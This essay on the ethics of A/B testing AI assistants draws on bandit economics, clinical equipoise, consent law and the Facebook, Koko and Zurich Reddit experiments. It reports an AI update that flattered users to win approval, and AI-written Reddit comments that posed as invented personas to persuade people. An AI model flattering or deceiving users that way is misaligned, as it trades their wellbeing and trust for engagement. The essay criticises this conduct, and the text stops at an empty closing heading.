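*Incentivizing exploration* (2014) studies a planner who pays short-sighted users to try arms they would otherwise avoid, and who must weigh those payments against the rewards from what it learns. In its example, everyone knows that arm 1 gives a reward of 0.9, and someone will try arm 2 for a payment of 0.4. Half of the time arm 2 turns out to be better by 0.1, so later users gain 0.05 each on average, and it takes eight of them to make up for the payment.

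Paying users to explore is cheaper when the platform keeps earlier results secret. If the second user doesn't know arm 1's reward, a payment of 0.1 is always enough to get them to try arm 2. A platform that disclosed the reward would need to pay 0.4 half of the time, or 0.2 on average. Kremer and colleagues conclude that a planner with money should spend all of it on the second user and leave the rest of the scheme unchanged.

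Payments also change who takes part. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis note that payment for joining a medical trial may appeal more to poorer patients, and that a discount doesn't fully make up for a bad meal.

### Two providers with the same problem

A chat provider has to keep its users while it learns. Mansour, Slivkins and Wu (2017) introduced a model of this problem in *Competing bandits*, and Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) combine the model with simulations in *Competing Bandits*. Two firms offer the same arms, and neither knows which is best. Users arrive one at a time and choose a firm, the firm chooses an arm, and only that firm sees the reward. Each firm commits to one algorithm at the start and wants as many users as possible.

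Suppose first that every user picks the firm with the higher expected reward. In the example with two arms, a greedy firm that has served one user offers the next one 0.7 on average, while a firm that hides exploration in its advice offers 0.6. An offer of 0.6 was enough to persuade a user with no alternative, but a user who can choose picks the greedy firm. The greedy firm then learns from that user, while its rival learns nothing and still offers 0.6, so every later user also picks the greedy firm. Aridor and colleagues prove that a firm facing a greedy rival loses all users as soon as it departs from the greedy choice. Both firms therefore choose to be greedy. In the example, users end up with about 0.775 each instead of the 0.8 they could have had.

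The result changes if a small share of users pick a firm at random, perhaps because they pay no attention to its reputation. The exploring firm then keeps learning from those users, and if its algorithm is much better than its rival's, it eventually attracts all the other users. But a rival can defeat it by copying its algorithm and making the greedy choice a small fraction of the time. The copy learns more slowly, but at each point users expect slightly better results from it.

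If users instead become gradually more likely to choose a firm as its lead grows, a better algorithm wins more often, though it may attract only slightly more than half of the users. Firms have no reason to improve if users choose at random. In the model, firms therefore have the strongest incentive to explore when competition is moderate, a pattern that economists have long discussed for innovation in general.

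### What the simulations found

The simulated users see each firm's average reward over its last 100 users, but not its algorithm, and choose the firm with the higher average. Each run has ten arms and 2,000 users, and each firm first serves a warm-up group that can't choose between firms. The table shows the share of users that a firm using Thompson sampling wins against a greedy firm.

| Approval rates of the ten arms | 20 warm-up users | 250 warm-up users | 500 warm-up users |
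|---|---|---|---|
| One at 70%, the rest at 50% | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| Spread evenly from 25% to 75% | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| Often close to 0% or 100% | 31% | 72% | 75% |

Exploration hurts a firm most when some arms are terrible and the firm has had little time to find them. In the last row, with 20 warm-up users, every user went to the same firm from the start in at least half of the runs. Aridor and colleagues call this a death spiral, in which a firm with a slightly worse reputation gets fewer users to learn from and falls further behind.

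When 10% of users in the same setting chose a firm at random, the Thompson firm's share was 43% after 2,000 users and 76% after 10,000. Without random users, it stayed near 30%. So random choice can help a better algorithm recover, but slowly.

Aridor and colleagues also gave one firm a head start of 200 users. In the setting with many extreme arms, this incumbent did best with Thompson sampling whatever the newcomer did, because it could make its mistakes before it had a competitor. Against that incumbent, a greedy newcomer won 12% of users, and one that used Thompson sampling won 0.3%. When the researchers made the incumbent forget its data but keep its reputation, the greedy newcomer's share rose to 34%. When the incumbent kept its data but lost its reputation, the share was 15%, so the data contributed more to its advantage than the reputation did.

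Users did best when one firm had a head start, because that firm explored. Adding more greedy firms didn't help users, although one might expect several firms to be less likely to all get stuck on the same bad arm.

### Users who leave for good

The simulated users each arrive once, but an assistant's users come back, and a bad answer can make them leave. Suppose a user would ask 100 more questions and approve of 70 of the answers, and each bad answer has a 1% chance of making the user quit. One answer from a variant with 60% approval instead of 70% loses an average of 0.1 thumbs-ups immediately. It also adds a 0.1% chance of losing the 70 future thumbs-ups, or another 0.07. The provider's expected loss per exposure rises from 0.1 to 0.17 thumbs-ups.

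That extra 0.07 is the provider's loss, since a user who moves to an equally good assistant loses little. The risk of losing users therefore makes a provider more careful than ordinary regret would, but only about answers that users recognize as bad.

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) shows that departures also change which arm is best. In its example, 40% of readers click on 50% of economics articles and 40% of sports articles. The other 60% of readers click on 28% of economics articles and 39% of sports articles. Everyone leaves after the first article they don't click on. The best policy recommends sports at first and switches to economics after six clicks, because a reader who has stayed that long is more likely than a new reader to be in the first group. Always recommending sports gets only about a dozen fewer clicks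 per million readers, but its regret still grows in proportion to the number of readers.

In *Learning with Abandonment*, Johari and Schmit (2018) consider a platform that sets a level, such as how many emails to send, and permanently loses any user whose hidden limit is below that level. They prove that the platform should pick one level and keep it, rather than start low and raise it gradually. If raising the level from 0.3 to 0.5 is worthwhile for those who stay, then 0.5 was worthwhile from the start, because anyone who leaves at 0.3 would also leave at 0.5. With limits spread evenly between 0 and 1 and revenue proportional to the level, the best level is 0.5, which drives away half of the users at once.

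So the platform learns nothing useful by experimenting on one user and has to compare users instead. But if annoyed users sometimes stay, the best policy is to experiment on each user until the platform is confident, then settle on a level. *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience* (2021) models this tolerance as a patience budget that shrinks with each bad action.

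This fits assistants better, since people put up with many wrong answers, but tolerance can be mistaken for interest. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) surveyed people who use shopping and video recommendations, and 70% said they would leave and not return if they had to tolerate more and more poor suggestions. That figure may overstate how many would leave, since saying so is much easier than doing it. Before leaving, people who are tolerating poor suggestions still open products without buying or skim through videos. Similarly, someone who rephrases a question to an assistant three times may look like an active user.

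### Code Orange

In October 2025, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The goals in a linked memo included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

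Turley recalled that when OpenAI began tracking in early 2023 how often people used ChatGPT, some colleagues asked why it mattered. A spokeswoman told the Times that OpenAI looks at whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful.

The Times gives no figures for how many people had left ChatGPT for a rival or used two assistants side by side, although the competing-bandits model depends heavily on this. Competition is harsher when people keep two assistants open and use whichever has been better lately. People who always use one for work and another at home, regardless of recent quality, are more like the model's random users, and both firms get data from them whatever the firms do. If an assistant remembers months of someone's conversations, that person is less likely to leave, so the provider can explore on them with less risk of losing them.

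### Less exploration or a different target

AI companies seem to be exploring despite fierce competition, contrary to the model's prediction that it would push firms to stop. OpenAI bought an A/B testing company shortly before the Code Orange, and Cursor ships new checkpoints several times a day in a crowded market.

One reason is scale, because the simulated firms explore with a large share of their early users, while a big provider can test on 1%. If a variant has 10 points less approval than the default, giving it to 1% of users lowers average approval by 0.1 points. That drop is small compared with chance variation. With reputation measured over 100 users and approval near 70%, chance alone typically creates a gap of more than six points between two equally good firms. The test would therefore lower the provider's share of users only from 50% to about 49.4%, a loss of about 12 in every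 1,000 users it would otherwise win. A newcomer can't limit its tests to such a small share of its users. The one-point A/B test puts 33,600 people on the variant, which is one in 24,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users but a third of the users of a product with 100,000.

Providers can also learn from people other than their own users, by paying raters or watching which features succeed elsewhere. In the model, a firm learns only from the people who choose it, so the model probably overstates how long an early data lead would last for an assistant. The firms in the model also can't change their algorithms in response to a rival, whereas the Code Orange was such a response.

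The most serious mismatch is that the model assumes the reward that attracts users is also the benefit they receive. Kremer and colleagues make the same assumption about TripAdvisor when they argue that a company that depends on visitor numbers has nearly the same goal as a benevolent planner. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) likewise treats the platform's goal as typically well aligned with social welfare. But the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 brought more people back each day and was worse for some of them.

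Suppose users approve of honest answers 70% of the time and of flattering ones 78% of the time, and honest answers serve them better. A greedy firm that starts with honest answers may never try flattering ones. A firm that explores finds the flattering style and takes its rival's users. Better exploration then leaves users worse off, which reverses the model's conclusion about welfare.

Tests of return visits also need relatively few users. If half of users come back on a given day, a 5% rise takes the figure to 52.5%. By the rule of thumb, detecting this takes 6,400 users per arm, while detecting a doubling of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 takes 240,000. A company in a hurry can run dozens of return-visit tests for each harm test. This makes competition more likely to redirect exploration than to end it, although the memo doesn't show which tests or launches it changed. Fear of losing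 users should still discourage variants that people dislike immediately, such as slow or careless ones.

### Early access as payment

Aridor and colleagues suggest that firms able to set prices might compensate early users for exploration and perhaps prevent death spirals. AI companies can already offer early access to a new model instead of money. In the earlier example of a variant that is probably slightly worse, each test answer received 0.004 fewer thumbs-ups on average. Over 100 answers that is 0.4 fewer thumbs-ups, which many enthusiasts would accept for early access.

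An opt-in programme such as the "alpha" phase that OpenAI promised also limits reputational damage. Volunteers who get a bad answer know that it came from an unfinished model, and people outside the programme never see it. This may matter more to a small company, which doesn't have hundreds of millions of users among whom a failed variant could go unnoticed, than to OpenAI.

But volunteers are probably also the users most likely to have a rival's assistant open, so a provider that tunes its model to their reactions may be competing for the users it finds hardest to keep. A usage credit would reach a wider group. A $5 credit for each of the 33,600 people on the variant in the one-point test would cost $168,000, which a large provider could easily afford. The credit would be worth most to the first few thousand of them, who try the variant when the provider knows least about it.

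## Equipoise: when it is acceptable to randomize between two answers

A usage credit might make up for a worse chat answer, but in medical ethics, compensation doesn't justify giving a patient worse treatment. A doctor owes each patient the best treatment known. In a randomized trial, chance picks the treatment, so a doctor who believes one option is better would be giving some patients the one they think is worse. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argues that a patient's consent doesn't solve this, because a competent doctor shouldn't offer an inferior treatment in the first place.

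The usual solution is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better, so that nobody knowingly gives patients the worse one. People disagree about whose uncertainty counts.

### One doctor's uncertainty or a profession's

Theoretical equipoise exists when one person judges the evidence for two treatments to be exactly balanced, and it rarely lasts. Suppose a doctor thinks every recovery rate is equally likely for treatments A and B. If the first patient on B recovers and the first patient on A dies, the probability that B is better rises from 50% to 83%, and the doctor has lost equipoise after two patients. Freedman adds that each pair of patients contributes as much to the final statistics as any other, so a doctor who would hesitate to enrol the last pair should also hesitate to enrol the second.

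Trials often hide early results from the doctors and show them only to a monitoring committee. Freedman thinks this doesn't help, because doctors also have a duty to find out what bears on a patient's treatment. He compares agreeing not to look with failing to call the laboratory for a patient's test results.

His alternative is clinical equipoise, which is disagreement within the expert community. The argument has four steps:

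1. Researchers run a trial because competent doctors disagree, or soon will. Some prefer A and others prefer B, and each side accepts that the other has evidence.
2. Good medicine is what the profession accepts on published evidence. Doctors earn a licence by learning that knowledge, and malpractice cases compare them with their colleagues.
3. A doctor's private preference therefore creates no duty if it rests on evidence that wouldn't convince those colleagues.
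4. While the disagreement lasts, A and B both count as good medicine, so a patient assigned to either one gets proper care.

A doctor who prefers B can therefore enrol patients in the trial, even if she would want B for her own family. She may have to tell patients about her preference, and those who trust her judgment over the profession's can decline.

Freedman requires both clinical equipoise at the start of a trial and a design under which a successful result could be expected to settle the disagreement. He would reject a trial of Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy, because no experts support it. He would also reject a trial run under conditions so artificial that no doctor would change treatment because of its results.

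The third step is the most open to challenge, since a doctor's minority view may be well founded. Freedman answers that a licence certifies a doctor's knowledge, not their ability to guess.

London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, describe expert opinion as a spread from certainty that treatment A is better to certainty that treatment B is better. In their account, a trial treats its participants acceptably only if at least a "reasonable minority" of informed experts favours each treatment. They leave open how large that minority must be. They also argue that the best time for a trial is when a few well-informed experts favour a new treatment and most still prefer the old one. If researchers wait until opinion is evenly split, the two camps may have become too attached to their views for a trial to persuade them.

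### Shifting patients as results arrive

A trial can also change the odds of receiving each treatment while it runs. William Thompson proposed this in the 1933 paper that introduced Thompson sampling, and statisticians now call it response-adaptive randomization. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes another early version, play-the-winner, in which the next patient gets the same treatment after a success and the other one after a failure. This rule involves no randomness, so L. J. Wei and S. Durham proposed a randomized version in 1978.

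The simplest urn design starts with one ball for each of two treatments. The researchers draw a ball to choose a patient's treatment, then return the ball to the urn. If the patient does well, they add a ball for that treatment. If not, they add one for the other treatment.

Robert Bartlett and colleagues in Michigan used this rule in a 1985 trial on critically ill newborns. The new treatment, extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), passes a baby's blood through a machine that adds oxygen. The first baby got ECMO and survived, and the second got conventional treatment and died. An urn that started with one ball for each treatment would now hold three for ECMO and one for conventional treatment, so the third baby would have a 75% chance of ECMO. If every later baby got ECMO and survived, the tenth would have a 91% chance. The second baby was the only one to get conventional treatment,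 and all 11 babies who got ECMO survived.

Only one baby received conventional treatment, so critics questioned whether this was a proper randomized trial. If the treatments were equally good and one of the 12 babies was going to die, there was about a one in 12 chance that it would be the baby on conventional treatment. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that ECMO made no difference, and otherwise thought all survival rates equally likely, would lower that 50% to about 13% after seeing the results. A sceptic who started at 90% would still be at 58%. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) similarly concludes that stopping the trial was sensible only if people had good reason beforehand to expect an effect.

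Doctors who knew how badly such babies usually fared did have a reason to favor ECMO. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) models a case in which 20% of babies survive with conventional treatment and 80% with ECMO. Its best design usually stops after about two patients per treatment. At a 20% survival rate, 11 survivors in a row would happen about once in 49 million tries. But this reasoning assumes that the babies in the trial were as ill as earlier ones, and researchers randomize to avoid that assumption.

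The trial's lopsided result was one reason for a second trial in Boston, which used fixed randomization, and a third followed in the UK. Later trials confirmed that ECMO works, and it is now a standard treatment. So the 1985 design spared babies the worse treatment in one trial, but it left enough doubt that researchers assigned more babies to that treatment afterwards. By Freedman's conditions, the 1985 trial may have started in equipoise, but it was poorly designed to settle the disagreement. Few trials used response-adaptive randomization over the next 20 years.

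*Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) argues that the urn rule is too variable. In 114 of 10,000 simulated trials, the rule assigned more babies to conventional treatment than to ECMO, which never happened with the design the paper proposes.

### What adaptive trials gain and lose

Fixed trials can also harm participants. Chien and colleagues cite a trial that tested whether the drug AZT could stop pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. Researchers gave AZT to 239 women and a placebo to 238. Tests found HIV in 16 newborns in the AZT group and 52 in the placebo group. Later researchers calculated that an adaptive design could have saved 11 newborns without a significant loss of efficiency.

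Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of 200 patients in which 25% would recover on one treatment and 35% on the other.

| How patients get a treatment | Average number who recover | Trials in which the worse treatment got over 20 more patients than the better one |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss for each patient | 60 | 7% |
| Randomized play-the-winner | 61 | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 14% |
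| Everyone gets the better treatment | 70 | None |

Thompson sampling achieves half of the possible gain, but it is twice as likely as a coin toss to give many more patients the worse treatment. It does much better with 654 patients. An average of 220 recover, compared with 196 in the coin-toss trials, and the risk of giving many more patients the worse treatment falls to 4%.

Critics also say adaptive trials are worse at detecting a difference. Robertson and colleagues reply that this criticism comes mostly from studies of Thompson sampling and similar methods. Other rules keep the trial's power while reducing the number of patients who do badly. But in this example, the best-known of these rules has a target of assigning only 54% of patients to the better treatment, and about 61 recover. It is therefore hard to get both a large benefit to participants and strong evidence.

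A very uneven split can also delay the answer for everyone else. A trial with equal groups needs about 654 patients for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A trial that gave 90% of its patients the better treatment would need about 1,700. About 170 of them would get the worse treatment, instead of 327, so 16 fewer participants would miss out on recovery. But if 50 patients join a month, the uneven trial takes about 20 months longer. If doctors elsewhere treat 1,000 patients a month with the old treatment until the result is known, about 2,000 more people miss out on recovery. If the disease were rare and had few patients, the uneven split would be the better choice.

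Drift, a change in the patients over time, can also bias an adaptive trial. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but 40% of the first 200 patients recover and 60% of the next 200, who are less ill. An adaptive trial splits the early patients evenly and, after some lucky results for treatment B, gives it to 180 of the late patients. The overall recovery rate is then 53% on B and 43% on A. Comparing only patients who joined in the same period removes this bias, but it leaves just 20 late patients on A. In *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) cite substantial changes over time as a reason to avoid some adaptive designs, though they defend such designs in general.

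The ethical objection is that investigators who give B to 90% of a trial's patients seem to have decided that B is better, so they should stop giving anyone A. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, report that the statistician Colin Begg calls response-adaptive randomization "explicitly unethical". They reply that equipoise has never required experts to be evenly split. They argue that if it is ethical for 40% of experts to prescribe a treatment to all their patients, it can't be unethical to give a trial participant some chance of getting it. The published version of *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* also rejects the assumption that a trial's randomization odds express anyone's belief.

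This answers the objection at the start of a trial, but less well near the end, when the trial's own results may have persuaded the 40%. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, points out that for people who think equipoise has gone, shifting the odds only partly solves the problem, because some patients still get the inferior treatment. Shifting makes most sense when the evidence leans towards one treatment but hasn't convinced the profession.

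Patients who join an adaptive trial late are also more likely to get the better treatment than those who join early. The ethicist Spencer Hey argues in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* that researchers shouldn't present an adaptive trial to patients as more likely to help them. The trial is testing whether the treatments help, so only the benefit to future patients can justify the burden on participants.

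### Three cases for an assistant

Suppose an assistant randomly gives users a roast chicken recipe as numbered steps or as a paragraph. The people who cook from it are the best judges of layout, and they disagree about which is better, so equipoise holds. London and colleagues would ask whether the answer is worth knowing, since a medical trial of two options that everyone regards as interchangeable wastes money and patients' effort. A recipe test requires so little of either that a small improvement may justify it. But if the paragraph version omits the safe cooking temperature for chicken, the relevant experts are food-safety specialists. None of them would defend the omission, so the provider should fix the recipe without testing it.

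An assistant could answer a person in distress by asking what has happened or by immediately suggesting that they call a helpline or a friend. The expert community here is clinicians, because the engineers who built the answers have no special knowledge of which one helps. Clinicians do disagree about such answers, as they did when they judged responses for OpenAI. Clinical equipoise holds if a reasonable minority of them would defend each answer for someone in this person's state. It doesn't hold for an answer that agrees with a person's delusions, however many users like it.

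Freedman's second condition is harder to meet. Clinicians would not change their minds just because one answer got more thumbs-ups. They would want to know how people were doing weeks later, which usually means recruiting those people into a study. Slow outcomes also make adaptive randomization impractical because, as Baas and colleagues point out, a trial can adapt only if results arrive in time.

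Two trials from 2025 collected this kind of evidence. Researchers at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to four weeks with Therabot, a therapy chatbot, or to a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, and symptoms fell more in the chatbot group. In a study of nearly 40,000 visits, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, gave a randomly chosen group of clinicians an AI tool that checked their decisions. They reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, but no significant difference in how patients said they recovered. Neither trial compared two chatbot answers, so a provider couldn't use them to decide whether a reply should begin with a question or a helpline. Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list also can't show that it is as good as a therapist.

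**A cheaper model believed to be slightly worse.** If everyone who has compared the models thinks the cheaper one gives worse answers and has no other benefit for users, there is no equipoise, even if the provider saves money. London and colleagues do allow experts to count cost and convenience, so there could be equipoise if users get faster answers, lower prices or more questions a day. People who wait a long time for every answer might reasonably prefer the cheaper model.

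Medicine has similar trials, which compare the approved dose of a drug with a lower dose that some experts expect to work equally well. Such a trial needs a margin, the largest loss that the researchers would accept. A provider that would accept a one-point drop in approval needs about as many users as the one-point A/B test described earlier, if the models are really equal. The provider also has to keep comparing new models with the original one. Otherwise, if it replaces its default ten times and allows a one-point loss each time, approval could fall by ten points even though every new model passed its test.

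### Objections to the comparison

Freedman's argument relies on the medical profession, which licenses its members and agrees on standards, but nobody licenses chatbot makers or certifies good answers. London and colleagues rely less on the doctor's role. They hold that researchers must not knowingly expose people to something they credibly believe is worse than another available option, which would apply to anyone who runs an experiment. Their version still depends on a community of informed experts. Providers can turn to doctors and lawyers for medical and legal questions, but nobody has comparable authority on how flattering a chatbot should be, so equipoise is a much less definite guide there.

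The stakes are also usually small. Freedman discusses the statistician Paul Meier, who thought most people would give up a modest expected gain so that others could learn something valuable. Freedman doubted this would work in medicine, particularly for very ill patients. Meier's view seems right for a test of recipe layouts, but it is less convincing when a seemingly harmless change is tested on so many people that a wrong answer could seriously hurt a few of them. A provider should therefore consider the worst plausible answer as well as the typical one.

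Another objection is that companies mostly test variants that their makers expect to be better, so nobody is undecided. This rules out theoretical equipoise but not clinical equipoise, which allows everyone to have a firm opinion as long as the opinions differ. The makers' enthusiasm shouldn't count for much by itself, since they have a stake in the launch. OpenAI's staff disagreed about the April 2025 GPT-4o update before its release, so the A/B test arguably met Freedman's first condition. It failed the second because a measure of what users liked couldn't settle a dispute about flattery.

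A standard medical treatment has the profession's support, while an assistant's default may be only the last model that won a test. Medical defaults can be weak too. Doctors were widely prescribing the drug tolbutamide for early diabetes when a 1970 trial strongly suggested that it was ineffective and possibly harmful, and many refused to believe the result. A lack of evidence for a default is a reason to test it, because users who keep getting it are also taking a risk.

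Baas and colleagues' reply to Begg can be adapted to assistants. If it would be acceptable for a company to give a new model to every user, it is hard to see why giving it to a random half would be worse. Randomizing at least lets the company find out which model is better. But the argument depends on the launch being acceptable, so it can't justify testing a model that no informed person outside the company would recommend to the users who get it.

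## Consent, ethical review and law

A doctor running a trial in equipoise still needs a committee's approval and each patient's consent, but a company usually needs neither to test two versions of an assistant on its users.

### When a test counts as research

The main US regulation on research with people is the Common Rule (45 CFR Part 46). It requires approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs a study's risks and benefits, and in most cases it also requires participants' informed consent. The University of North Carolina glossary entry *Human Subjects Research (HSR)* defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person whom an investigator learns about through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses.

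An A/B test is systematic, and the company intervenes when it chooses which system answers. But most such tests fall outside the federal rule on human subjects for two separate reasons. The company runs the test to decide which version to launch, not to produce general knowledge. The rule also covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or has chosen to regulate (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2018).

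| Test | General knowledge? | Federal link? | Does the Common Rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company compares two versions to decide which to launch | No | No | No |
| A company pays for its own study of loneliness and publishes it | Yes | No | No |
| A university uses a federal grant to test chatbot replies on volunteers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A federal agency compares two versions of its own help chatbot | Usually not | Yes | Probably not |

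A company's study may need review by an institutional review board (IRB) if a university is a partner, because many universities review all their staff's research, whoever pays for it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules, which private companies have to follow. Its definition of research, which Marshall University lists alongside the Common Rule's, covers any experiment that involves a "test article", such as a drug or medical device. A company testing a chatbot as a treatment for depression could therefore need an IRB, but a company testing a general assistant that people happen to ask about depression probably wouldn't.

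### Facebook and consent through terms of service

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on its home page. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) wanted to know whether emotions spread between people online. One experiment left out positive posts and another left out negative ones. Each time a feed loaded, each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. Each experiment had a control group that lost a similar share of posts at random.

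When Facebook users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points. Updates averaged about 40 words, so this is one fewer positive word in about 25 updates. Removing negative posts had an equally small opposite effect. The study still caused an outcry because nobody had asked the users for consent. The paper's only entry condition was using Facebook in English, so the sample may well have included teenagers and people with depression.

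The paper claimed that users had consented by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy, "constituting informed consent for this research", because software counted the emotional words and no researcher read any posts. That argument addresses privacy, but someone who lets a company process their posts hasn't agreed to let it hide their friends' positive posts. Forbes later found that Facebook had added the word "research" to the policy in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

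Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its IRB had no authority over the experiment because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. Inder Verma, editor of the journal that published the paper, wrote that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. He was still concerned that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

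Terms of service can give a company permission to change its product and use the data it collects, but informed consent under the Common Rule requires researchers to tell people that they are in a study, what it is for, how long it lasts, what the foreseeable risks are, and that they can refuse or leave without penalty. When Tom signed up for his assistant, nobody had planned the test that gave him a short answer about his deposit, so no document he accepted could have described it. If he disliked the terms, he could only stop using the product. Terms also don't bind people outside the conversation, such as the other person in a quarrel that a user asks about.

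### Koko's AI-written support messages

Koko is a free service on which people in distress receive supportive messages from other users. In October 2022 it let these helpers use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft replies that they could edit, send or reject. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that the test covered about 4,000 users and 30,000 messages. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages people had written alone, and response times halved to under a minute. Despite the higher ratings, Koko ended the test after a few days because its co-founder, Rob Morris, thought the exchanges "felt kind of sterile."

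In January 2023 Morris described the test on Twitter and wrote that once people learned a machine had helped, "it didn't work". Readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people who were asking for help. Morris replied that the people he meant were himself and his team. He said that Koko explained the feature when people joined and that each message included a note about Koko Bot. But Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* cites a New Scientist report that users did not seem to have received any warning up front.

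According to *Discord's Kokobot Triggers an Ethics Controversy*, Morris said the test didn't need informed consent because participants had opted in, Koko had anonymized their identities and a person checked each reply. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023) reports that he also relied on the standard user agreement. The opt-in argument depends on who opted in, because a helper who chooses to use a drafting tool can't consent for the person who receives the message.

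Koko neither needed nor received IRB approval. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told Gizmodo that companies should "overly disclose" when they depart from standard care. After criticism, Koko's clinical advisory board planned to discuss IRB approval for later tests.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich consulted the university's ethics committee. From November 2024 to March 2025, they secretly posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. The researchers posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

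Some comments were generic, some imitated the forum's style, and some were tailored to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their earlier posts. The researchers reported success rates of 17% for generic comments and 18% for personalized ones, against about 3% for human commenters. But the 1,783 comments earned only 137 deltas, a rate under 8%, so the higher rates probably come from a narrower set of comments. The prompt also let the models invent personas. Willison (2025) points out that the result may only show that making up experiences helps debaters win, whether or not a machine writes the comments.

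The bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* prints the instructions for the model that profiled posters. Those instructions included the false statement that the users "have provided informed consent".

The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules against AI comments but defended the study. They argued that telling people would have made the study unfeasible, that the subject was important to society and that they had checked every comment for harm. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes them as saying the study's benefits "substantially outweigh its risks".

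The forum's moderators replied in a public notice, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), that they would have refused if asked. They denied that secrecy was necessary, since OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without contacting any users. They also described a harm that no individual's consent form would cover, which is that people come to the forum to argue with other people, and undisclosed bots damage that for everybody. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asking whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

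The moderators have the stronger case on necessity, though a downloaded copy shows only whether judges find an argument persuasive, not whether it would have changed the original poster's mind. Recruited participants can fill part of that gap. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different versions of a chatbot. One version argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without disclosing this. After eight weeks it had shifted views by about one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

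Ethical review failed in Zurich partly because the committee's advice was not binding. The committee had told the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules fully. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on general values to personalized ones without going back to the committee.

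The university gave the study's leader a formal warning but called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. Reddit banned the accounts and announced that it was making formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. Swissinfo reports that the data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling. The committee said it would review such projects more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

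In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, sets out when researchers may skip consent. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge must justify skipping consent. The researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. A study inside a community needs permission from whoever is responsible for that community, as a study in a school does. Hurst thinks the trauma-therapist persona probably meant the Zurich study was no longer low-risk, although she admits she might not have foreseen this.

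An ordinary A/B test of recipe layouts would meet most of Hurst's conditions, but not the requirement to tell people afterwards. A test of a more agreeable model on people who ask about their mental health might not meet the first condition.

### What OpenAI did when it asked first

OpenAI has also run a study with consent, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. An IRB approved the plan. In a companion study, OpenAI surveyed over 4,000 users and used software to look for emotional cues in millions of conversations without staff reading them.

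The random assignment is the same as in an A/B test. Nearly everything else differs from the test that preceded the April 2025 update:

| | OpenAI and MIT study | GPT-4o test of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What participants knew | That they were in a study | OpenAI did not announce the test |
| Outside review | IRB approval | OpenAI describes none |
| What the company measured | Loneliness, social contact, emotional dependence, problematic use | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use |
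| Smallest difference it could reliably detect | About 11 points between two ways of talking | One point or less, given enough users |

The last row assumes a yes-or-no outcome that applies to half of participants. With 327 people for each way of talking, the rule of thumb for sample sizes gives a smallest detectable difference of √(16 × 0.25 / 327), or about 11 percentage points. People who know they are in a study may also behave differently. A consented study is therefore a poor way to choose between two nearly equal versions, but researchers can use it to ask participants about loneliness, which the live test didn't measure.

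### Do people object to experiments as such?

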